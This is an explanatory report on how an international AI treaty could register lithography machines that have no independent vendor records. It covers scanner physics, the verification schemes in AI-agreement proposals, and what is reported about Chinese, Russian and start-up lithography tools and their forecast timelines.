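# Registering domestically built lithography scanners and non-optical patterning tools under an AI treaty

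## What would a lithography registry record, and which tools lack vendor records?

A lithography registry would be an international list of the machines that print circuit patterns onto computer chips. It would record each machine's identity, location, capability, and status, such as working, stored or scrapped. No such registry exists and no treaty calls for one. The idea comes from proposals for international AI agreements, most of which would limit or monitor the specialised chips developers use to train AI systems. Estimating how many of those chips a country could make requires knowing, among other things, which lithography machines it has.

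For most of the world's lithography machines, a registry could start from vendor records. ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan built nearly all the machines now used in advanced chip factories, or fabs, and each company keeps records of what it sold and where it installed it. The difficult cases are the tools without such records: machines that China builds for its own fabs, machines from programmes in Russia and Belarus, the products of new companies, and tools that form patterns without projecting light through a mask.

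### How a pattern gets onto a chip

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to do the matrix arithmetic of machine learning very fast. Like other chips, it starts as part of a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 mm across. The fab builds the chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and a stack of metal wiring above them.

Each patterned layer goes through much the same cycle. The fab coats the wafer with resist, a film that changes chemically under light. A lithography machine then uses a lens to project a shrunken image of a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, onto the resist. A developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, and the fab etches or deposits material through the gaps and strips off the remaining resist. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

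A modern fab uses a scanner to project the mask's pattern onto the wafer. The scanner lights the mask through a narrow slit while the mask and wafer move in step, then shifts the wafer and repeats the process on the next patch. A patch measures at most 26 by 33 mm, and the largest AI processors nearly fill that area. Only some layers, called critical layers, have features fine enough to need the fab's best scanner. Older, cheaper machines can handle the others.

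*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states that most AI chips are made with versions of the "five-nanometre" process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and that probably only two or three plants can run it. "Five-nanometre" is a trade label, and the finest wires in such a process repeat roughly every 30 nm. A lithography machine has to achieve this repeat distance, called the pitch.

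### Resolution, overlay and throughput

Resolution is the finest pattern a machine can print. Engineers usually state it as a half-pitch, which for evenly spaced lines is the width of one line:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture (NA) is the sine of the widest angle at which light converges on the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else: the illumination, the mask design and the resist. For a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25. A mask with evenly spaced lines of pitch p splits the light into separate beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams differ by wavelength / p. At least two of these beams must pass through the lens to form an image of the lines. The lens accepts a range from −NA to +NA, so the pitch cannot be smaller than wavelength / (2 × NA), and the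 half-pitch cannot be smaller than 0.25 × wavelength / NA.

With deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nm and air under the lens, NA reaches about 0.93 and the limit is 52 nm. Immersion scanners replace the air with water, whose refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength raises NA to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a shorter wavelength of 13.5 nm. At an NA of 0.33, their limit is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm, although ASML rates these machines at 13 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32. The newest EUV design has an NA of 0.55 and a theoretical limit near 6 nm.

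These numbers don't settle which chips a machine can make, because a fab can use multiple patterning, which builds one fine layer from several exposures or added process steps. A fab can split a dense set of lines between two masks and print them one after the other, with the second set falling in the gaps of the first. Or it can print coarse lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two narrow lines for each coarse one. In principle, doing this once takes an immersion scanner from a half-pitch of 36 nm to 18 nm, and doing it twice takes it to 9 nm. Multiple patterning adds process steps, defects and scanner time, but TSMC ran its first 7-nanometre process without any EUV and used that process to make NVIDIA's A100 accelerator of 2020. A registry limited to EUV machines would have missed every scanner used in that process.

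Overlay is the alignment error between one layer and another, measured in nanometres. If a wire is 20 nm wide and the contact above it lands 10 nm to the side, the chip probably fails. When a fab splits one layer between two masks, overlay also matters within that layer, because shifting the second set of lines by 3 nm widens the gaps on one side by 3 nm and narrows those on the other side by the same amount. A machine with an excellent lens but poor overlay could therefore print a good test pattern and still be useless for making an advanced processor.

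Throughput is the number of wafer layers a machine patterns in an hour. A current immersion scanner patterns more than 250. Some electron-beam tools draw much finer lines than any immersion scanner but take hours or days to pattern a single wafer.

A useful registry entry for capability would record at least the tool's wavelength, numerical aperture, overlay and throughput, along with who measured them and when. A model name would not be enough, because makers upgrade stages, software and light sources after installation, so a machine may perform better five years later than when it left the factory.

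### What proposals for AI agreements say about the machines

People who write about AI agreements have thought much harder about chips than about the machines that make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals into categories. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of where chips are, three include inspections of fabs, and two include export controls on fab equipment. None of the categories is an inventory of that equipment.

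The closest thing to one is older and is not among those eight. In an appendix, Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a hypothetical agreement under which states would keep an international body informed about their most advanced AI chips and their chipmaking machines. They would report which machines they have and each one's location, specifications and identifier. Fabs and sites upstream in the supply chain would also file accountancy reports on the machines. Baker considers three ways to cheat. A state might declare its machines but understate their output, which inspectors could counter with instruments on the production line and monitoring at the factory gate. It might hide a machine inside a declared fab, so inspectors would look for undeclared machines and check the building against its declared layout. Or it might build a secret fab,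 for which Baker relies on satellites and other intelligence, challenge inspections, and monitoring of fab suppliers' sales.

This scheme's logic is sound. If a state has truthfully reported every site with chipmaking machines, every machine there and every machine's output, then it has no secret production. But Baker explicitly presents the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could do the job, not as a policy suggestion, and which equipment to monitor remains an open question. Several of the checks also rely on suppliers, with the closest surveillance aimed at the "highly centralized" ones. Monitoring a supplier's sales works well when the supplier is in another country and has its own reasons to cooperate, but much less well when it answers to the government under suspicion.

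In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest two ways inspectors could use a record of the lithography machines in a fab. The presence of an EUV machine would show what kind of chips the site can make, and the number of lithography machines, or simply the floor area, would put an upper bound on how many it can make.

The following round figures are assumed only to illustrate such a bound. A scanner that patterns 250 wafers an hour and runs for 80 per cent of the year makes about 1.75 million exposures. If each wafer of accelerators needs 40 exposures on a machine of this class, one scanner supports about 44,000 wafers a year. At 60 large processors to the wafer, half of them good, that comes to 1.3 million working chips. For comparison, Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on counts by the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of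 frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. A scanner can't make chips without the rest of a fab, but the estimate still suggests that a registry of machines has to be far more exact than a registry of chips. Baker's system aims to catch "many" hidden chips and can tolerate missing a few, whereas a few missed scanners could support the production of millions of chips a year.

The bound on chip output is proportional to throughput and inversely proportional to the number of exposures, so an inspector who is wrong about either by a factor of two is wrong about the number of chips by a factor of two. ASML can supply the throughput of its own scanners, but for a machine that no outsider has run, the figure comes from the state that wants the estimate to be low. Wasil and colleagues do not discuss this case, though they list concealing manufacturing capability as the obvious way to defeat a fab inspection.

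*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which key parts of the chip supply chain would register their production facilities with a central verifier. Companies would document transfers of components, and inspectors would visit fabs to check, among other things, that capacity matches what the operator claims. These visits include inventory audits, which could cover scanners, but the registry itself lists facilities rather than individual machines. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking critical components such as EUV machines through their narrow supply chain would probably prevent covert chip production for years, though this depends on whether other ways of producing chips become viable.

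The fullest legal text is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI. Within 120 days, each party must submit a register of its larger chip clusters, with location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and then update it at least every 90 days. Parties must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as working until the treaty body has certified its destruction. These rules would suit scanners too, but Article VI, which covers production, has no equivalent register for machines. It provides for monitoring of chip plants and "key inputs", for which the commentary gives EUV machines as an example, but leaves the definitions and monitoring methods to an unwritten annex.

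The draft controls transfers of chipmaking equipment more strictly than chip sales. Chip sales between parties are presumed approved, but a transfer of equipment for making AI chips needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, even when the machine stays inside one country. The draft justifies this on the grounds that chips age within a few years while production capacity lasts, so a state could join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. The rule would cover a Chinese toolmaker selling to a Chinese fab. It would be harder to apply to a company that builds a machine for its own use, and impossible to apply to a machine the Council doesn't know about. Another article restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips, which on a strict reading includes work on a better domestic scanner. Enforcing that restriction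 would require knowing how well the existing scanner performed when the agreement began.

The 2026 proposals discuss this gap but do not fill it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that fabs capable of making frontier chips are too large and complex to hide today. As AI developers learn to do more with less computing power, they write, smaller and simpler fabs would become worth hiding, and tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would then strengthen the controls. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) rates losing the ability to track new chip production as difficult to reverse, and lists a more diffuse supply chain as a possible cause. None of the provisions described above specifies how to draw up and check a first list of machines that a state has built for itself.

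Diplomacy is even further behind. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and that the political will for an agreement like the one they proposed did not yet exist.

### Vendor records and why their independence matters

A vendor record is a maker's file on a tool it has sold, held outside the control of the state that uses the tool. The sales part would typically contain the contract, serial number, configuration and export licence. The installation part contains the address, the date and the results of the acceptance test, in which maker and customer agreed that the machine met its specification for overlay, throughput and other measures. The service part covers visits, replaced modules, upgrades, software versions and sometimes a move to another building, for as long as the maker services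 the machine.

The service records are probably the most valuable to a registry. An export licence shows that a machine left the country and where its owner said it was going. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment assume that end use can be verified after the sale, but do not provide a way to verify it. A maintenance engineer who has recently visited the machine can provide some of that verification.

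Makers' records give inspectors an independent check on a state's declaration. If a state declares 40 immersion scanners and the makers' records show 43 deliveries, inspectors know that three machines need explaining, and they have the serial numbers. If both lists show 40, the match is some evidence that the declaration is complete, because the makers had no part in drawing it up and no obvious interest in hiding an omission. The records can go out of date, for example when a machine is resold or serviced by someone else, but they still establish that the machine was built.

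Suppose a country declares 40 scanners from a domestic toolmaker. A fab cannot run a scanner without calibration data, maintenance logs and correspondence about faults, and the toolmaker will have its own copies. These records may be excellent, but both companies answer to the government under inspection. If the government is hiding three more scanners, it can order both companies to remove them from their files, and both lists will show 40. The lists would also match if it were hiding nothing, so the match gives inspectors very little reason to believe one story over the other.

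Domestic records are weak evidence, but they are worth collecting because years of service logs, parts invoices and shift rosters are tedious to forge consistently, and a single mismatch gives inspectors something to investigate. The records can support a case that also rests on physical evidence, but they aren't enough on their own.

Under this definition, whether a tool has a vendor record depends on whether the vendor's file is held outside the user's country. The maker's nationality matters only because it affects where the file is held. A Chinese scanner exported to a third country would have a vendor record, in China. An ASML scanner in a Dutch fab would not strictly have one, because the Dutch government has authority over both the seller and the buyer, and the same is true of an American start-up's tool in an American fab. This may help diplomatically, because a rule for tools without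 independent records would not single out one country. Non-optical tools vary. Canon sells nanoimprint machines, which press a template into liquid resist, and an exported one comes with an ordinary vendor file, but a laboratory that builds its own electron-beam system may have no sales record of any kind.

Supplier concentration usually appears in this literature as a source of control, because governments can cut off the supply when few companies make the machines. Barnett adds that it makes production easy to monitor, because few facilities are involved. It also means that outside suppliers hold records of the machines. A state that replaces imported scanners with its own removes both these records and the chokepoint.

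### Baseline and continuity of knowledge

A registry would have to establish what inspectors call a baseline and then maintain continuity of knowledge. The baseline is the first verified inventory, against which inspectors check every later change. Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record showing that an item, once verified, has not been swapped, altered or moved unseen. Scher and Thiergart describe the same two steps for AI chips: first locate them, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the fabs, and then keep them under watch with cameras or mechanisms on the chips themselves.

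The baseline count and the continuity of monitoring can fail separately. Suppose inspectors verify 40 scanners, mark each one for later identification, and seal the parts that determine its performance. If a camera then stops working for a month, continuity is broken for the machines it covered, and inspectors have to verify them again. The problem is limited because everyone knows which machines are in doubt. A mistake in the baseline is worse. If there were actually 43 scanners on the first day, every later inspection will still find the 40 listed machines in place with their seals intact, and each clean report will make the wrong count seem more reliable.

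Scanners are in some ways easier to track than chips. A scanner weighs many tonnes and needs a cleanroom, so a fab can't swap one overnight. But a fab can replace a light source or wafer stage during ordinary maintenance, which may give the scanner better overlay or higher throughput than the registry lists. The registry therefore has to keep continuous records of the main modules as well as the whole machine.

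For an imported scanner, the vendor record gives inspectors a list to start from, and its service entries can fill some of the gaps between their visits. For a domestically built scanner, inspectors would have to construct the baseline from what they can count, measure and test themselves, in a country whose government may want fewer scanners recorded.

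## Which scanners has China built, and how much is known about them?

Inspectors building that baseline would start from what outsiders already know about Chinese scanners, which comes from company statements, press reports that mostly cite unnamed people, and a little analysis that tries to reconcile the two. It is fairly clear that China makes and sells older types of scanner and has at least one working immersion machine. It also seems to have an EUV prototype that produces light but has not made a chip. The number of machines is much less clear, and none of these sources contains an independent measurement of any machine's capabilities.

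The scanners differ in the wavelength of light they use. An i-line scanner uses the 365 nm line of a mercury lamp, a KrF scanner uses a krypton fluoride laser at 248 nm, and an ArF scanner uses an argon fluoride laser at 193 nm. ArF scanners can be dry or immersion, and the immersion type has water between the lens and the wafer. Engineers call both KrF and ArF machines deep ultraviolet, or DUV, so a headline about a "Chinese DUV machine" may refer to technology from the early 1990s or to a far more capable machine.

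### SMEE's dry scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) dates from 2002, when a state technology programme gave it the job of building a dry ArF machine. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a history of SMEE's products. Only the i-line machines have sold steadily. A KrF machine brought in about $50 million in the early 2010s before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. The SSA600, a dry ArF machine for 90-nanometre chips, reached the prototype stage in 2011 and got little further. Most customers used SMEE's machines for packaging, which connects finished chips to each other and to a circuit board and needs much coarser patterns than chipmaking does. In 2025 SMEE spun off its packaging business as AMIES and kept the work on scanners for the wafer itself.

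SMEE claimed more success in November 2026, when it exhibited a cutaway model of a dry scanner platform, in i-line and KrF versions, at a trade fair in Shanghai. Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*, a state media report, relays SMEE's claims that "multiple units" run on the production lines of leading Chinese logic and memory makers, have helped produce more than 10 million wafers and operate more than 92 per cent of the time. HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主* gives the model names as SSC800 and SSB800. SMEE also claims that more than 90 per cent of the key components are domestic, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

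These are a company's statements about its own product, and they are hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's judgement five months earlier that SMEE had failed to break into wafer patterning. Both could be partly right if a few machines work well in a few fabs. The number of machines cannot be worked out from the wafer total alone. A machine exposing 150 wafers an hour for 92 per cent of the year would expose about 1.2 million wafers a year. If SMEE's total of ten million counts every exposure, it represents about eight machine-years, which could mean four machines running for two years. If it counts finished wafers, and each passed through SMEE's machines ten times, it represents about 80 machine-years.

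### The immersion scanners of Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

The first credible report of a Chinese immersion scanner in a fab came in September 2025. *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (Van Gerven, 2025) relayed a Financial Times report that SMIC, a leading Chinese contract chipmaker, was testing a machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. The machine was meant for 28-nanometre chips and perhaps for 7-nanometre ones with multiple patterning. The Financial Times' sources said Yuliangsheng aimed for mass production as early as 2027.

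Yuliangsheng has reported ties to Huawei through SiCarrier, an equipment maker in Shenzhen. TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025) lists SiCarrier as a shareholder in Yuliangsheng, while the AI Futures Project calls it the parent company and describes it as a Huawei spin-off. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, according to Stanciuc's *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (2026). The same article cites a second Financial Times investigation, which reported that Huawei funds the lithography suppliers, helps to place their machines in fabs and is testing the Yuliangsheng scanner on its own production lines. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that SiCarrier brought etching and deposition tools but no lithography machine to a Shanghai trade show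 in 2025.

On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that another maker, an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai, had begun mass-producing immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* summarises the report, which put output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, its competitor Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Two days later Reuters named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

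Aishengna's corporate details are much better documented than its work. Corporate records show that it was established in August 2023, has registered capital of seven billion yuan (about $1 billion) and belongs to two state-owned shareholders. Corporate and recruitment records also show that it shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng. But the claims that Aishengna makes scanners and has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE come from only one unnamed person, who spoke to Reuters, and the production figures come from The Information's two unnamed sources. Aishengna has no website and did not answer Reuters' questions.

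### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese government project had built a prototype EUV machine. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of that report, Huawei is closely involved, former ASML employees supplied essential knowledge, and the team used parts from older foreign machines. The prototype produces some EUV light but is far from making working chips.

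Xataka's *Zeiss asegura que China va 15 años por detrás de sus ópticas* reports that the machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and that SMEE did the final integration. SMEE's role remains uncertain, because the AI Futures Project had found only a few EUV patents from the company and doubted that EUV was a priority there. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment. He gave no date, and his statement confirms a programme but not a machine. The same autumn, a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited a 15-watt EUV light source, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes is not itself a scanner.

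| Maker and machine | Light | Furthest stage reported | Evidence | Number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE i-line machines; packaging business now at AMIES | mainly i-line | Steady sales, mostly for packaging | AI Futures Project; fairly firm | Not stated |
| SMEE SSC800 and SSB800 | i-line and KrF, dry | Volume production | SMEE's own claims, relayed by Global Times and HK01 | "Multiple" |
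| SMEE SSA600 | ArF, dry | Prototype in 2011, few or no sales | AI Futures Project and Tom's Hardware; firm on commercial failure | Unknown |
| SMEE SSA800 | ArF, immersion | Possible prototype | Rumour and a deleted post; weak | None confirmed |
| Yuliangsheng 28-nanometre machine | ArF, immersion | Trials at SMIC and Huawei | Unnamed people, relayed by van Gerven and Stanciuc; fairly firm | At least one |
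| Aishengna machine | ArF, immersion | Production begun | One unnamed source in The Straits Times, two in The Information; moderate | About 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027 |
| Shenzhen prototype | EUV | Produces light, no chips | Reuters' sources, relayed by AI Futures Project; fairly firm | One |

### Where the reports conflict

Published descriptions of how poorly the SSA600, SMEE's 90-nanometre machine, sold can be mistaken for a count of machines. In different places the AI Futures Project writes that it had negligible sales, that it had no commercial sales, and that there is no evidence SMEE shipped any dry ArF machine. Tom's Hardware writes that it never reached sustained sales. An investor can treat these statements as equivalent, but a registry can't, because a fab may own a machine that it never uses. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker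 had ever dared to activate such a machine in its fab, which leaves open whether any fab had one switched off. A declaration would therefore have to cover idle and stored machines as well as working ones.

In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28-nanometre machine, but the post soon disappeared. Tom's Hardware treats this as a retraction, but the claim may have been true and deleted because the government wanted it kept quiet. Outsiders can't tell which. Inspectors could find out by asking to see every prototype SMEE had built, including dismantled ones, but only if the treaty required states to declare prototypes.

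The confusion over the SSC800/10 came from its model number. In December 2025 China's science ministry announced a contract for the SMEE machine, and observers connected the "800" with the rumoured SSA800 immersion scanner. Later reporting identified it as a KrF machine for 110-nanometre work. SMEE displayed a dry SSC800 in November 2026, which is consistent with that report. Inspectors can avoid this sort of mistake by examining the machine itself and recording its wavelength and whether there is water under the lens.

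Reports conflict on whether Aishengna has begun delivering its first five immersion scanners. On 29 July 2026 Reuters described deliveries as due later in the year. The next day DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that they were already under way. About three hours later, Li's *China's DUV shock* (2026), from the same outlet, said only that the company was reportedly coordinating "limited production". DIGITIMES may have had better information, or an editor may have reported planned deliveries as under way. The writers may also have meant different things by delivery. A scanner leaves the factory in modules, and the customer then has to install, calibrate and accept it, which can take months. The registry would need a separate date for each of these steps, since in ordinary speech "delivered" can describe both a machine in crates and a machine printing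 wafers.

TecnoAndroid's *Huawei sfida ASML*, drawing on the second Financial Times investigation, reports a third production figure, a plan for 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, and associates it with Huawei and Yuliangsheng. Aishengna has reportedly absorbed people from Yuliangsheng, and the two share an address. 聯合新聞網's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, another account of the investigation, adds that Yuliangsheng and SMEE are developing several DUV prototypes together. The total may therefore be 12, if that figure includes Aishengna's five, or 17 if the plans are separate. It is also unclear whether either figure includes the machines already on trial, or whether all 12 are immersion scanners. Because companies share staff and premises, counting machines by company name is unreliable, and each machine would need its own identity in the registry from the day it is assembled.

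The accounts also disagree about what the Yuliangsheng machine has done. The wording in 聯合新聞網 could mean that SMIC has already made 7-nanometre chips with it. Van Gerven and TecnoAndroid describe this only as a possibility. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips with imported scanners, and a writer could easily confuse that with production on the Yuliangsheng machine.

### The missing performance figures

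Aishengna has disclosed nothing about its operations, and none of the accounts above gives an overlay, throughput or numerical aperture for its scanner or Yuliangsheng's. SMEE claims that its dry machines match foreign equivalents in imaging and are "rapidly closing in" on them in overlay and throughput, but gives no figures for either. Outsiders don't even know how powerful the EUV prototype's light source is.

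The phrase "28-nanometre machine" is a trade label, like "five-nanometre", and does not give the width of the lines the scanner prints. No immersion scanner can print 28 nm lines in one exposure. The label suggests that the machine has water under the lens and a fairly high numerical aperture, but it does not indicate overlay.

ASML does publish such figures. For the NXT:1980Di, which Chinese fabs have imported in large numbers, it specifies a numerical aperture of 1.35, a finest half-pitch of 38 nm and a throughput of 275 wafers an hour. It gives overlay as about 1.6 nm when the same wafer table holds the wafer for both layers, and about 2.5 nm when two different machines print the layers. The AI Futures Project treats this model as capable of 7-nanometre production, so it is a reasonable benchmark for a Chinese scanner.

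JP Morgan analysts quoted by Reuters in July said that moving from a handful of tools to tools fit for high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Reuters' own source acknowledged that the Aishengna machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Five Chinese machines would also amount to less than 4 per cent of the about 130 immersion scanners ASML expects to ship in 2026.

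### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate when Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7-nanometre chips will be in large-scale commercial use, and when Chinese EUV scanners that can make 5-nanometre chips will reach the same point. Its estimates rely almost entirely on the history of ASML, which had 98.7 per cent of the immersion market in 2024 and is the only company to have brought EUV to commercial production.

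Its industry-level method measures how long the technology took to mature worldwide and adds that period to the date when China began. Its product-level method finds the old ASML machine most similar to China's best current one and adds the time ASML took to get from that machine to the milestone. Each method gives an early and a late date, and the forecasters use the midpoint as the median.

| Milestone and method | Starting point in China | Period added | Result |
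|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry, early | SMEE begins, 2002 | 30 years: Nikon's first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7-nanometre production (2018) | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry, late | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 27 years: ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7-nanometre production (2018) | 2038 |
| Immersion, product, early | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 8 years: comparable ASML machines (2007) to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2033 |
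| Immersion, product, late | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 11 years: comparable ASML machines (2007) to TSMC's 7-nanometre production (2018) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | National plan sets EUV as a goal, 2015 | 23 years: first EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5-nanometre production (2020) | 2038 |
| EUV, industry, late | Serious development begins, 2021 | The same 23 years | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12 years: ASML demonstration machine (2008) to TSMC's 5-nanometre production (2020) | 2037 |
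| EUV, product, late | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 14 years: ASML demonstration machine (2006) to TSMC's 5-nanometre production (2020) | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project concludes that a forecast should start from the mid-2030s for immersion and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who predicts either for the 2020s needs strong reasons. It notes that the machines could come sooner because Chinese engineers know which of ASML's approaches failed, can hire its former staff, can take imported machines apart and have generous state funding. Increasingly capable AI systems may also speed up some of the research. The machines could come later because Chinese suppliers have less experience than ASML's suppliers had, export controls restrict the other equipment that a test fab needs, and chipmakers prefer ASML's machines wherever they can get them.

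Treating these as base rates is sensible, but they rest on one company's history. The product-level dates also depend heavily on the choice of 2007 as the matching year, which the forecasters had to base on press reports. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004. If the Yuliangsheng prototype is closer to that machine, the same calculation gives 2036 to 2039, three years later. A measured overlay figure would be better evidence for the match than more press reports.

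### What the July news changes

The forecast had already assumed that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine in 2025 and that mass production might begin in 2027, with something like ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009. That machine could make 28-nanometre chips but was still some way from high-volume 7-nanometre work. Some of the press nevertheless treated the start of production as a refutation of the forecast. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the July report with a forecast that was "barely a month old".

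Production in 2026 would be a year ahead of that schedule. If the Aishengna machine is as good as the NXT:1950i, adding the six to nine years from ASML's history gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. If it isn't that good yet, even this one-year shift is too large. The industry-level dates don't change because they depend only on when China started, which is a weakness of the method. Twenty machines in ordinary production in 2027 would be much stronger evidence of faster progress, and the AI Futures Project names adoption by chipmakers as the indicator to watch.

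Shorter forecasts are usually for easier milestones. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. Xataka reports that the Chinese government hopes to make chips with EUV in 2028 and that many analysts find 2030 more realistic. A group of prominent Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed a domestic 28-nanometre production system, stable 14-nanometre production and a trial 7-nanometre line as goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. China could meet all of these and still have no large-scale commercial production on domestic EUV scanners until the late 2030s. Tom's Hardware confused completion with commercial use when its headline had the first viable 7-nanometre-capable scanner "completed by 2038", since 2038 is the late end of the range for commercial use.

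### Working machines and commercial machines

For a treaty, the earlier milestone may matter more. The AI Futures Project excludes machines that make "a few working chips under controlled conditions" because it wants to know when China can supply its industry. By its own account, ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. A registry limited to machines in commercial use would have omitted them for those 13 years.

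Commercial use also requires that a machine compete with the alternatives, but a government that wants chips badly enough can waive that requirement. Suppose, for illustration, that five domestic scanners each pattern 100 wafers an hour and run half the time, making about 2.2 million exposures a year in total. At 40 exposures a wafer, as in the earlier example of an imported scanner, that is enough for about 55,000 wafers. If each wafer holds 60 large processors and only one in five works, the scanners still yield about 660,000 working chips a year. No contract chipmaker would choose to run a line like that if it could buy ASML's machines. The figure assumes that overlay is good enough for some chips to work, and with a bad enough scanner none would. Without an overlay measurement, an inspector couldn't tell whether the scanners could produce any working chips.

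Domestic scanners can also increase the output of advanced chips without printing any critical layers. If SMIC uses Chinese machines for its less demanding layers, its imported scanners have more time for the difficult ones. Even SMEE's KrF machines could help by taking over any suitable work that imported scanners now do. The AI Futures Project could not establish where in its process SMIC is testing the Yuliangsheng machine, so outsiders do not know whether SMIC has begun shifting layers this way.

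Chinese fabs are in no hurry to depend on domestic scanners. 聯合新聞網 reports that SMIC still relies mainly on ASML for volume production, and that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2026, would stop both the sale and the servicing of immersion scanners in China. If passed, it would push fabs towards domestic machines, and ASML's service records on the scanners already there would gradually go out of date.

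## What lithography tools are being built in Russia, Belarus and by new companies?

Russia is well behind China in lithography. Its first machine to reach the market is for 350-nanometre chips, a 1990s technology, and its next, for 130-nanometre chips, is a prototype. Three Russian research groups also propose machines that use far shorter wavelengths and could in theory pattern advanced chips. Two new companies, Substrate in the United States and Lace Lithography in Norway, make bolder claims and have more results to support them.

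### The Zelenograd steppers and Planar's part in them

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC), on the outskirts of Moscow, leads Russia's work on conventional machines. It develops steppers, which print a whole patch of the wafer at once instead of scanning it.

ZNTC finished developing the 350-nanometre stepper in spring 2025, under government tenders it won in 2021. The machine prints a patch of 22 by 22 mm on wafers up to 200 mm across, compared with 3.2 by 3.2 mm for its predecessor, according to www1.ru's *First 350 Nanometer Photolithographer in Russia Developed in Zelenograd* (2025). vpk.name's *Российский 350-нм фотолитограф оценили в 500 млн рублей* gives its throughput as 43 wafers an hour at the 200 mm size, its weight as 3.5 tonnes and its price as 392 million roubles (about $5 million). The same article gives the wavelength as both 354.7 nm and 365 nm. The first is more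 likely, because ZNTC uses a solid-state laser, and a common type produces 354.7 nm light when its frequency is tripled. The mercury lamp that the laser replaced has a wavelength of 365 nm.

It is unclear whether any customer has a production machine yet. In August 2026, CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов* (2026) reported that ZNTC had already handed one to a company in the Element group, a Russian chipmaker. A month later, CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said the first machine would go to the sensor maker Mapper in December and the second to Element. The later account fits Element's contract better. www1.ru (2025) reported that Element's company signed in September 2025, and ZNTC quotes 18 months for delivery after an advance payment, which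 points to spring 2027. Mapper processes at most 5,000 small wafers a year, so the stepper could pattern one layer on all of them in about 80 hours.

The 130-nanometre stepper is at an earlier stage. On 7 August 2026, ZNTC completed the development stage that produced the prototype, five months late. The work included two prototype 193 nm lasers from the company Lassard. ZNTC's head, Anatoly Kovalev, told CNews that preliminary tests were still to come and that he planned to sign production contracts in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* says volume production is unlikely before 2029.

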